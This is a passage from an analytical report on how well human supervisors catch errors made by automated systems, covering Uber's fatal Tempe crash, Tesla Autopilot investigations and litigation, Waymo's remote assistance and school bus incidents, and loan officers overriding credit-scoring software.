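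The benefit of a more reliable car disappears if the driver's attention falls too far. Suppose one car mishandles 100 of every 10,000 hazards and a second car mishandles 10. If the driver catches 95% of the first car's errors but, after months of smooth driving, only 40% of the second car's, five hazards get past both driver and car with the first car and six with the second. These figures are invented, but a carmaker would need real ones to show that a driver and its system together are safer than a driver alone.

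Even an attentive driver may have too little time to step in. When a car approaches a red light, the driver can't tell whether the software has missed it until the car fails to brake. At 15 metres a second, a typical speed in town, a gentle stop at 3 metres per second squared begins 37.5 metres before the line. An emergency stop needs 16 metres. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake has about 21 metres, or 1.4 seconds, to react, which is less than the average takeover time at Level 2. Braking earlier would be safer, but a driver who did that at every light would be doing much of the driving.

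### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo with driving software that was still in development, and employed an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at about 45 mph, or 20 metres a second. The NTSB reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator:

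| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
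| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Begins to steer |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was walking into the car's path.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay also gave the operator a chance to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. One second is less than half the average takeover time at Level 2. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the car did not brake hard even to reduce the force of the impact.

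The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on the phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Vasquez had already completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin responding. The operator would have had to brake within 1.9 seconds of the car leaving a bend to stop before reaching Herzberg. That is slightly quicker than the Level 2 average, but braking later would still have slowed the impact and might have given Herzberg time to get out of the way.

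Uber had removed other protections. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two people to one to run more test cars. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

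Uber had no dedicated safety manager either, and supervisors rarely watched the video of operators. Nine months after the crash, the company resumed testing with two people in each car, live monitoring of their attention and the Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It had also removed the one-second delay. The technical obstacles to these safety changes were evidently solvable.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal's commentary on the case, Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty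 to endangerment, a lesser charge, in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

This only partly fits Elish and Hwang's idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez could probably have prevented the death or reduced the severity of the impact, and was breaking Uber's ban on phone use. But Uber had caught 18 operators breaking that ban in the 11 months before March 2018, so it knew that a rule and a training course did not keep every operator watching the road.

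### Autopilot, the recall and the courts

Uber's operator was a trained employee on a fixed route. Tesla sold Autopilot, a partial automation system, to ordinary drivers, who could use it for years with no one supervising them. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated Autopilot for nearly three years and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part.

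According to InsideEVs, NHTSA examined 956 crashes and looked for patterns in 467 of them. In one group, a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle ahead when an attentive driver would have had time to respond. NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The regulator also thought the name "Autopilot" might encourage people to trust the system too much, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

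The crashes show that supervision failed repeatedly in situations where the driver had time to act. Their number can't establish whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous, because it doesn't account for the distance driven or the crashes the system prevented.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all of its cars on US roads, for a software update meant to keep drivers attentive. In its defect report, quoted by NHTSA, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the update worked. Gizmodo reports that updated cars had crashed and that NHTSA's preliminary tests had raised concerns. A few crashes after the update don't prove that it failed, since even a good remedy would leave some. The update worked if drivers look away less often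 and crash less per mile than before.

A jury considered the same problem after a Tesla killed Naibel Benavides Leon in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. The driver, George McGee, dropped a phone and bent down to look for it (Claims Journal, 2026). The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Benavides and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV, and Angulo survived with serious injuries.

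In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the awards as $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled separately. Tesla argued that it shouldn't have to pay for what a distracted driver did and, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

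The case then went to a federal appeals court. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (ifeng, 2026). The limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The attorneys general argued that very large awards discourage useful inventions.

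Federal regulators have since turned to Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also handles city streets but still requires the driver to watch. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation covering 2.88 million cars. Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reprint of a Xinhua news agency report, says the regulator had 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the reports, a car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. In these cases, drivers may have had only a second or two to notice that the car was not stopping.

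NHTSA was already investigating the system over four crashes in poor visibility. In June 2026, it opened another inquiry after a Tesla Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told sheriff's deputies a driver assistance system was on. Investigators need the car's data to confirm this account, because a driver has a reason to blame the software.

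### Checking that the driver is watching

A car can check the driver's attention in several ways, some of which are easy to fool. Older Teslas measured force on the steering wheel, which drivers could imitate by jamming an orange into the wheel, according to InsideEVs. Tesla changed this check in later models. Even the driver's own hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where the driver is looking.

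A camera can track where the driver is looking, which takeover experiments suggest is a better thing to measure. When Zhang and colleagues pooled the data from these experiments, drivers took longer to respond if they were looking at something else or holding a device. Listening to something or doing a mental task made no significant difference. A camera that detects averted eyes and a phone in the hand would therefore catch two of the main causes of delay. It would miss a driver who stares at the road while thinking about something else, and that kind of distraction may affect the quality of a takeover more than its speed.

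The video from Tempe suggests what live monitoring could have done. In the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, so an alarm set to sound after three seconds would have gone off about seven times. During the final glance, it would have sounded about three seconds before impact. That would have left the operator roughly one second to start braking and still stop short of Herzberg, which is probably too little for someone who had been watching a screen.

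An alarm would have been more useful earlier. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. Uber's camera recorded this, but nobody was watching the video at the time. A system that stopped the car or alerted a supervisor when the operator looked down for that long could have ended the trip then.

Drivers may learn to respond to frequent alarms by glancing up just long enough to silence them. A carmaker can discourage misuse by slowing the car or switching off the automation for the rest of the journey, but this may annoy customers who bought the system to relax. The NTSB has pressed for better monitoring since a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, after which it asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged and alert them when they were not.

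### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

The best argument for supervised automation is that the driver and the car can each make up for the other's weaknesses. The car doesn't get tired or drunk, and the driver may understand a police officer's hand signals or a badly marked diversion. According to Tesla's figures, cars using its driver assistance travel much further between crashes than the average US car. If those figures compared like with like, they would be strong evidence that supervision works well enough, even if drivers don't always watch the road.

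However, drivers choose when to switch the system on, and they may use it mostly on motorways, which have no junctions or pedestrians. Suppose cars have 0.2 crashes per million kilometres on motorways and 1.0 in towns, whether or not the system is on. If 90% of the distance driven with the system on is on motorways, compared with 30% of other driving, the crash rate is 0.28 with the system on and 0.76 with it off. The system appears to make driving almost three times as safe, although it has no effect.

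A fair comparison must also allow for the driver, the weather and the age of the car. It must count the same kinds of crash on both sides, including those in which the driver took over a moment before impact. In *On vehicle automation federal regulators have some catching up to do*, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) complains that US regulators don't require complete data on crashes involving automation.

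IIHS, which US insurers fund, has tried to avoid part of the problem by studying particular models from BMW and Nissan. In *Convenience or safety system?*, its researchers found no convincing evidence that partial automation reduced rear-end and lane-departure crashes beyond what automatic braking and lane-departure prevention already achieved. The president of IIHS, David Harkey, compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024).

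This is weak evidence of either harm or benefit. The researchers did not know when drivers had the systems switched on, and drivers who seldom use a system will show little effect from it. Edmunds' *IIHS finds automation does little to make your car safer* notes that the cars were five to 11 years old and that newer systems may do better. It also reports that drivers using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, follow less closely and change lanes less often. Both should reduce crashes, so something else, plausibly inattention, may be offsetting the benefit.

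Automatic emergency braking, which intervenes only when a collision is near, has a much better record. IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance* reports that forward collision warning alone cut rear-end crashes by 27%, and that warning with automatic braking cut them by half. The extra reduction probably comes mostly from drivers who would have responded to the warning too late or not at all. Drivers with emergency braking still do the main task themselves, like the Kenyan clinical officers whose notes AI Consult checks.

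### Giving the driver notice

Conditional automation (Level 3) removes the driver's duty to watch the road, because the car must alert the driver when to take over. This avoids the worst part of partial automation, which is having to watch a road where nothing happens. But it also lets the driver become completely absorbed in something else.

The car therefore has to warn the driver early enough. According to one earlier review that Zhang and colleagues discuss, anything under seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, ten seconds is adequate. Drivers given more time also take longer to respond, by 1.35 seconds on average. This isn't necessarily bad, because they may be using the time to look around before they touch the controls.

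A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 300 metres in ten seconds. It can easily give ten seconds' warning of the end of a motorway, which is on its map, but not of an obstacle that its sensors detect much later. On Uber's test car, the laser sensor had a range of just over 100 metres and the radar up to 180 metres, or about three and six seconds at that speed. Newer sensors may reach further, but they can't detect an obstacle hidden by a lorry or a bend, and the car can't give any advance warning of a load that falls from the vehicle in front.

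A Level 3 car must therefore handle sudden emergencies without the driver, as Bainbridge's remedies would require. It must also be able to act when the driver doesn't respond, such as by slowing down and stopping. The driver then only has to take over at planned handovers, which people can manage much better, provided that a camera or another sensor confirms they are awake.

### Safety monitors in robotaxis

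Companies developing driverless cars often start by putting an employee inside to supervise, which was the job of Uber's operator. Unlike a carmaker dealing with private motorists, an employer can ban phones, watch live video, put two people in each car and keep shifts short. Uber required breaks only after 4.5 hours of continuous driving, far beyond Bainbridge's half-hour limit for attentive watching.

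Training has limits too. Uber's operators practised on a closed course with motorised dummies that acted as pedestrians, some crossing in the wrong place. Trainees who expect a dummy to appear will look for one, so the course could test whether they knew how to respond, but not whether they would still be watching on their seventy-fourth trip round the same route.

A monitor's ability to intervene also depends on where they sit. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with monitors in the front passenger seat, which has no steering wheel or brake pedal. Someone there can watch for problems, reassure passengers and ask the car to stop, but can't steer around a pedestrian. According to Carscoops, Teslas with no driver were also operating on public roads in Austin by February 2026.

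In October 2026, NHTSA was reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that, by the regulator's estimate, the petition covers about 1,000 vehicles. A monitor is more likely to correct this kind of error than to prevent a sudden collision, because a car may speed past a school for many seconds. But the monitor would have to notice the sign, know that the lower limit was in force and check the speed each time the car passed a school.

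## How well do remote staff support cars with no driver?

Remote staff can help a driverless car that has recognised a problem and can safely wait for an answer. They can't prevent a sudden collision or correct a mistake the car makes without asking them. Their answers can also be wrong, as one was for a car beside a school bus in Austin, or come too late, as some did during a power cut in San Francisco.

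### From question to answer

Remote assistance begins when a car meets something its software can't interpret with confidence, such as an unusual road closure. The car slows or stops, then sends remote staff its camera images with a question or a proposed plan. They answer the question, approve the plan or suggest another path. The software checks this advice against its sensor data and can reject it.

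In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how remote staff support their driverless vehicles. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote assistants for Aurora's driverless lorries to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. If no assistant answers, an Aurora lorry should still be able to pull off the motorway on its own. Motional's reply describes a robotaxi held up in a crowded pick-up area. An assistant might suggest two lane changes so that the car can get past the blockage instead of waiting for it to clear.

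The car can reject a remote assistant's suggestion or delay acting on it. In an example from the reply by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, an assistant suggested a route, but the car held back because a cyclist was about to enter that route. Waymo also reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant replies. The assistant is therefore in the loop only when the car waits for the answer.

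Waymo's assistants respond to requests, whereas a monitor inside a robotaxi watches the car and waits for it to go wrong. Every request gives the assistants something to decide, so the vigilance decrement should affect them less. Remote assistants can still get tired, and companies' working hours and break rules differ. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility, another company in Markey's inquiry, requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

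### Advising a car and driving it

In *remote driving*, a person in another place steers, accelerates and brakes, so any delay in the connection matters. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for the company's US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A remote driver would face this delay twice, once as the picture arrived and once as the command went back. At 15 metres a second, the car would travel 4.5 metres during the two delays with US staff and 7.5 metres with staff abroad. It would travel another 32 metres if the remote driver took as long to react as the average driver in a partially automated car.

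A half-second delay hardly matters when a car has stopped to ask for advice, but the car must avoid collisions by itself because the whole exchange, including the time the remote assistant needs to look and reply, takes what Waymo calls "a matter of seconds". On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, according to NHTSA. Waymo reported minor injuries. An assistant could hardly have looked at the scene and replied before the impact.

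Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. In its reply, Tesla says staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and that the car then limits them to 10 mph. This lets them move a car out of a dangerous position without waiting for someone to reach it. The low limit makes sense because a car at 10 mph travels only about 1.3 metres in 0.3 seconds. Waymo has a narrower tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, staff had never used it outside training.

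### What the companies wouldn't disclose

In early 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. The fleet has grown since then. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled 4,488 cars in November. At the earlier ratio, that many cars would need about 105 assistants, although Waymo expects its cars to send fewer requests for help per mile as the software improves.

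*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests reveals little about how well its software drives, since the cars resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility replied that companies count requests differently, so comparisons could mislead. Motional disclosed only that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. Its software has probably got better at passing these obstacles, but the percentages don't show whether the total number of remote interactions fell.

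Waymo's published figures don't show how often its cars need remote help. The cars drove about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 an hour. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants working without a pause could give 8,400 answers an hour, or one every 2.8 miles. The true rate might be one answer every three miles or one every 300. At one every three miles, the fleet would depend heavily on its staff and have none to spare in an emergency.

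May Mobility's concern about comparisons is reasonable, but regulators could solve the problem by defining what counts as a request. They would also need to know how often remote staff give wrong answers. Waymo must have some of this information, because it checks its assistants for correctness and speed and withdraws their certification immediately when they make a mistake. An outside audit that Waymo paid for found that its training and procedures followed industry guidance. This is useful evidence about how Waymo prepares its staff, but it doesn't show how often they answer correctly.

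Markey's office also found that Waymo was the only one of the seven with assistants abroad, and the only one where a large share of assistants had no US driving licence. Waymo responded that these assistants hold a Philippine licence and learn the road rules of the places they serve, and that only US staff handle the most complex cases, such as collisions.

Average one-way delays also varied between companies, from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Since the car keeps control while it waits, a wrong answer is probably a bigger risk than one that arrives half a second late.

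### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the side of a bus. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth human driver passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were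 still out. The car behind it, which had a human driver, followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus crashed.

The Waymo had stopped as the law required, but the agent's answer led it to commit a violation. The effect was the same as that of a false override. Without remote assistance, the car might have waited until the bus moved off, or it might have made the wrong decision itself. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the agent answered as they did.

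Neither the lack of a US licence nor outdated images from a slow connection seems likely to explain the agent's mistake, though Markey's office asks about both. The agent worked in Michigan, while the assistants with foreign licences work in the Philippines. The Michigan centre also has the shorter delay, and the bus was still showing its signals after the agent replied, so an image half a second old should have shown them too. More plausibly, the agent had a poor view, rushed or misread the question, but the NTSB's preliminary account doesn't establish any of these.

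The incident also exposes a weakness in the companies' assurance that their cars will reject dangerous advice. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors can detect the cyclist, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer about a bus's signals when uncertainty about those signals prompted the request for help. The software's check protects against advice that contradicts what the car has already detected, so it doesn't cover many of the cases where the car needs help.

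A company could ask a second assistant to confirm any answer that would let a car pass a possible school bus. If each assistant wrongly answered "No" once in 200 cases, and their mistakes were independent, both would do so only once in 40,000. An unclear camera image could mislead both, so the improvement would be smaller. But the extra check would delay the car by only a few seconds, and a wrong "No" could kill a child.

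### School buses and the software

A software fault had already caused Waymo's cars trouble with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* traces the problem to software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before the 5 November release. On 22 September, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then carried on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. In the incident that led to a federal investigation, a car stopped for a bus but then drove around its front and down its other side. NHTSA says the car passed close to students who were getting off.

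Waymo updated the software by 17 November and believed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month after the update and asked Waymo to stop driving when buses pick up and drop off children. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply, noting that the district had documented 19 violations. Waymo refused the district's request, according to safety engineer Phil Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. In December, Waymo filed a formal recall of 3,067 cars for the software update.

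On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 cars to assess whether that remedy had worked and to find the causes of the incidents after the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished the update. In at least one of these later incidents, on 12 January, a person gave the car a wrong answer. Better software for recognising buses would prevent such mistakes only if the car no longer needed to request help.

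The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the fault was on the road for about three months before the update and up to nine months of school followed. If Waymo's cars had passed ten stopped buses a month before the update and five a month afterwards, 30 incidents would have come before it and 45 after. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates. Still, the cars kept passing stopped buses after the update, so it didn't solve the problem.

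Waymo responds that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but Waymo is cited only when someone detects a violation. Koopman points out that many of the reports came from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record violations, while reports from Atlanta depended on people happening to see the violations.

Waymo's software failed differently on motorways. NHTSA describes a 2026 recall of 3,871 cars that could enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed. Hale reports that the larger recall in November followed 11 entries into closed lanes. A car that continues at speed has not treated the closure as a reason to stop and request help, so a remote assistant has little chance to intervene. This is the usual weakness of selective referral. Waymo's managers dealt with it by keeping the cars off motorways until engineers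 had a fix. This over-the-loop control, unlike remote assistance, works even when the car has not detected a problem.

### When too many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but sometimes ask staff to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests for confirmation came so close together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the traffic jams. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups.

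An illustrative calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a company has 3,000 cars, and each request occupies an assistant for 30 seconds:

| How often each car asks | Requests an hour | Assistants occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Once an hour | 3,000 | 25 |
| Every 20 minutes | 9,000 | 75 |
| Every five minutes | 36,000 | 300 |

The company would need slightly more than 25 assistants in the first case, because requests don't arrive at regular intervals. With 30 on duty, a standard formula for call centres predicts that about a quarter of the cars would have to wait, for six seconds on average. With 70, almost none would wait, and the staff could handle nearly three times the normal number of requests.

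If each car then had to stop and ask for help after every five minutes of driving, 70 assistants would be overwhelmed. They could give 140 answers a minute, enough to keep only about 700 cars moving at any moment. The other 2,300 would be stationary, each waiting about 16 minutes for an answer. A real fleet should do better, since Waymo's cars resolve most of their own questions and don't all drive in the same city. But any company that staffs for ordinary days will struggle when one event confuses hundreds of cars at once.

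Before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested three possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might have brought down the wireless connection, the cars might have rejected all the assistants' suggestions, or the system that sorts and assigns requests might have handled the surge badly. The backlog Waymo describes fits the third best, though a staff shortage could also have caused it. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive could then leave the whole line stuck, because the car at the front has to move first.

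The jams also suggest that a stopped car isn't always safe. One robotaxi waiting in a lane is a nuisance, but dozens can block a junction that a fire engine needs to cross. Office staff who process insurance claims can face a sudden backlog too, but it doesn't obstruct traffic. Smith argues that a car that pauses in moving traffic when a human driver wouldn't might belong at Level 3 instead of Level 4, where a car must handle its own failures.

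Waymo is now giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively", which removes some of the human checks. This is sensible if the assistants were mostly confirming the software's correct decisions, but risky if they were often correcting its mistakes. Waymo could find out by comparing the assistants' answers with what the cars would have done alone. It also plans to improve its emergency procedures with the city, which matters because a hazard other than a power cut could cause the next surge in requests for help.

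### Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo's strongest evidence is its crash record. In its letter to Markey, Waymo reports that its cars, in their first 127 million miles without a driver, were involved in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. If that is roughly right, a car can be much safer than an ordinary driver without a person watching the road. No comparable result supports partial automation, in which a person does watch the road.

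Comparing cars in the same areas makes Waymo's figures fairer than Tesla's, but it doesn't remove every difference. Robotaxis may work at different hours and on different streets from other cars in the city. They are also newer than most, and a modern car with good brakes should crash less often whoever is driving. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Counting them is right if robotaxis replace their journeys, but robotaxis might compare less well with a sober, attentive driver.

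The letter gives neither the number of crashes nor a margin of error. Serious crashes are rare, so the margin could be wide. For example, if human drivers would have had 30 such crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had three, the reduction would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 98%. Even a 71% reduction would be a large benefit.

Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, or roughly one for every 80 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have one or two deaths in 127 million miles, too few to show whether driverless cars do better.

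Koopman's more basic objection is that the software keeps changing. If the trouble with school buses was new in autumn 2025, he argues, the safe miles before it came from different software and did not predict how the new version would behave. The dates support him, since Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, and the faulty software came out in August. A long record shows that a company tends to produce safe software, but each new release needs its own tests.

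Crash figures also miss dangerous driving that hurts nobody. No child is known to have been injured in the school bus incidents, so they would not appear in Waymo's comparison. Koopman estimates that Waymo's cars may have broken the law around school buses about ten times as often as human drivers, although he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. His estimate conflicts with Waymo's belief that its updated cars do better than people. Settling the matter would require counting how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each meet a stopped school bus, and how often they pass it.

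A reader commenting on Koopman's article asked whether it is worth accepting cars that do worse in a few rare situations if they cause far fewer deaths and injuries overall. It probably is, if the only alternative is to go without them. But Waymo could have kept most of the benefit and avoided much of the risk by keeping its cars away from school buses at the start and end of the school day, as Austin's school district had asked.

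The crash record reflects the whole service, including the remote staff and the limits on where the cars may drive. Since assistants can't react quickly enough to prevent most collisions, the good record is probably due mostly to the software. It doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are, because they use different software and some have driven far less. Nuro, for example, told Markey that its cars had driven over 1.7 million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident, but by the rule of thumb that Lijo uses, they could still cause one about every 570,000 miles.

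## Do loan officers improve automated credit decisions?

Loan officers can improve automated credit decisions when they have information about the borrower that the software lacks. They tend to do worse than the software when they lack such information or have a reason to approve too many loans. Their overrides are also unusually hard to judge, because nobody sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

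### From a score to a decision

A typical lender first applies fixed rules, such as a minimum income, that exclude some applicants. Software then scores the rest by how likely they are to repay. The lender approves those above an upper cut-off, refuses those below a lower one, and sends the middle band to an underwriter, who assesses the risk of the loan. Sending only the middle band to a person is a form of selective referral. However, the EU's highest court held in the SCHUFA case that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

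The underwriter may check documents or phone the applicant before deciding. Many lenders also let underwriters reverse the software's approvals and refusals outside the middle band. Some underwriters can change the interest rate or the loan size too.

A useful log of overrides records the score, the recommendation, the underwriter's decision and the reason for it. For loans that go ahead, it also records whether the borrower repaid. The lender needs to log both approvals and rejections that go against the score. If it logs only the approvals, it won't notice an underwriter who keeps turning away good customers.

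### Why a low default rate can mislead

Suppose 1,000 applicants fall in the middle band, and 150 of them would default if they all received loans. The lender earns $1,000 on each loan that the borrower repays and loses $4,000 on each default. Two officers could handle these applicants very differently:

| | Approve everyone | Lenient officer | Strict officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 1,000 | 600 | 300 |
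| Defaults | 150 (15%) | 60 (10%) | 15 (5%) |
| Good borrowers refused | 0 | 310 | 565 |
| Profit | $250,000 | $300,000 | $225,000 |

The strict officer has half the lenient officer's default rate but earns the lender less than it would make by approving everyone. A manager who looked only at defaults would reward the wrong officer. The lender can compare the two officers' profits, but it can't tell whether either is better than having no officer, because it doesn't know how many of the applicants they refused would have repaid.

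The missing outcomes can also distort the software's risk estimates. Of the people the lenient officer approved, 10% defaulted. A model trained only on those loans would estimate the risk for the whole band at 10%, when it is 15%. If the lender then removed the officer because the band looked safe, the default rate would rise from 10% to 15%.

Lenders can check overrides in an applicant's favour more easily than overrides against one, because refusals produce no repayment record. If an officer approves 100 people whom the software would have refused, the lender can count how many default. At the profit and loss assumed here, the approvals are profitable if fewer than 20 default.

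Researchers can avoid part of this problem by randomly choosing which applications go to a person, or which lenders may override the software. They can then compare whole groups of loans instead of judging each override.

### Underwriters and software in car lending

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) compares human and automated underwriting at one of the ten largest car lenders in the US. The lender introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and gave each application an even chance of going to the software or to a person. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to some 140,000 loans.

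The software's loans had a profit rate of 29.1%, compared with 26.4% for the underwriters' loans. The default rate on the software's loans was 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 6.8%. Their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher, so some of the extra profit came from charging borrowers more. The lower default rate is better evidence than the higher profit that the software assessed risk well, especially as higher interest rates make loans harder to repay.

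The underwriters' incentives may explain part of the gap. Lenders compete for car loans, so an underwriter who wants to win business has a reason to offer a low rate. This lender required an exception and a higher rate when a high-risk borrower wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Just below that limit, the underwriters lent to riskier borrowers than the software did and charged them lower rates. After three years, the default rate on the software's loans in this group was 8 percentage points (38%) lower than on the underwriters' loans.

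Applications that are hard for software may be even harder for people. In the 2025 version of the car loan study, Jansen and colleagues report that underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results were much worse, while the software's stayed fairly stable. If this lender had sent only its most difficult applications to people, it would have given them the loans on which they compared worst with the software. These results conflict with the view of HIIG, a German research institute, which argues from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases.

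Each application in the trial went either to a person or to the software, so the trial did not test human review of the software's decisions. An underwriter who saw the software's recommendation might have done better than either alone. Random assignment gave both sides similar applications, but the figures for profit per loan cover only loans that went ahead, so they don't show how many good borrowers each side turned away.

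Some other car lenders still use underwriters. According to *When Models Fail*, the use of automated underwriting varies considerably between car lenders and even within them. One reason to keep some underwriters may be that a model trained on ordinary years could fail in a sudden crisis, such as the pandemic.

### Suppliers who could adjust the recommendation

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested what happens when lenders can change the software's advice. The lenders were 428 suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay for goods later. They subscribed to a service whose neural network scored each customer from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit.

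At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers gained an on-screen slider to raise or lower the limit, with instructions to use it to add their "expertise and private information". The other suppliers saw only the recommendation, but many of them could already depart from it to some extent, so the experiment compared suppliers who had more discretion with suppliers who had less.

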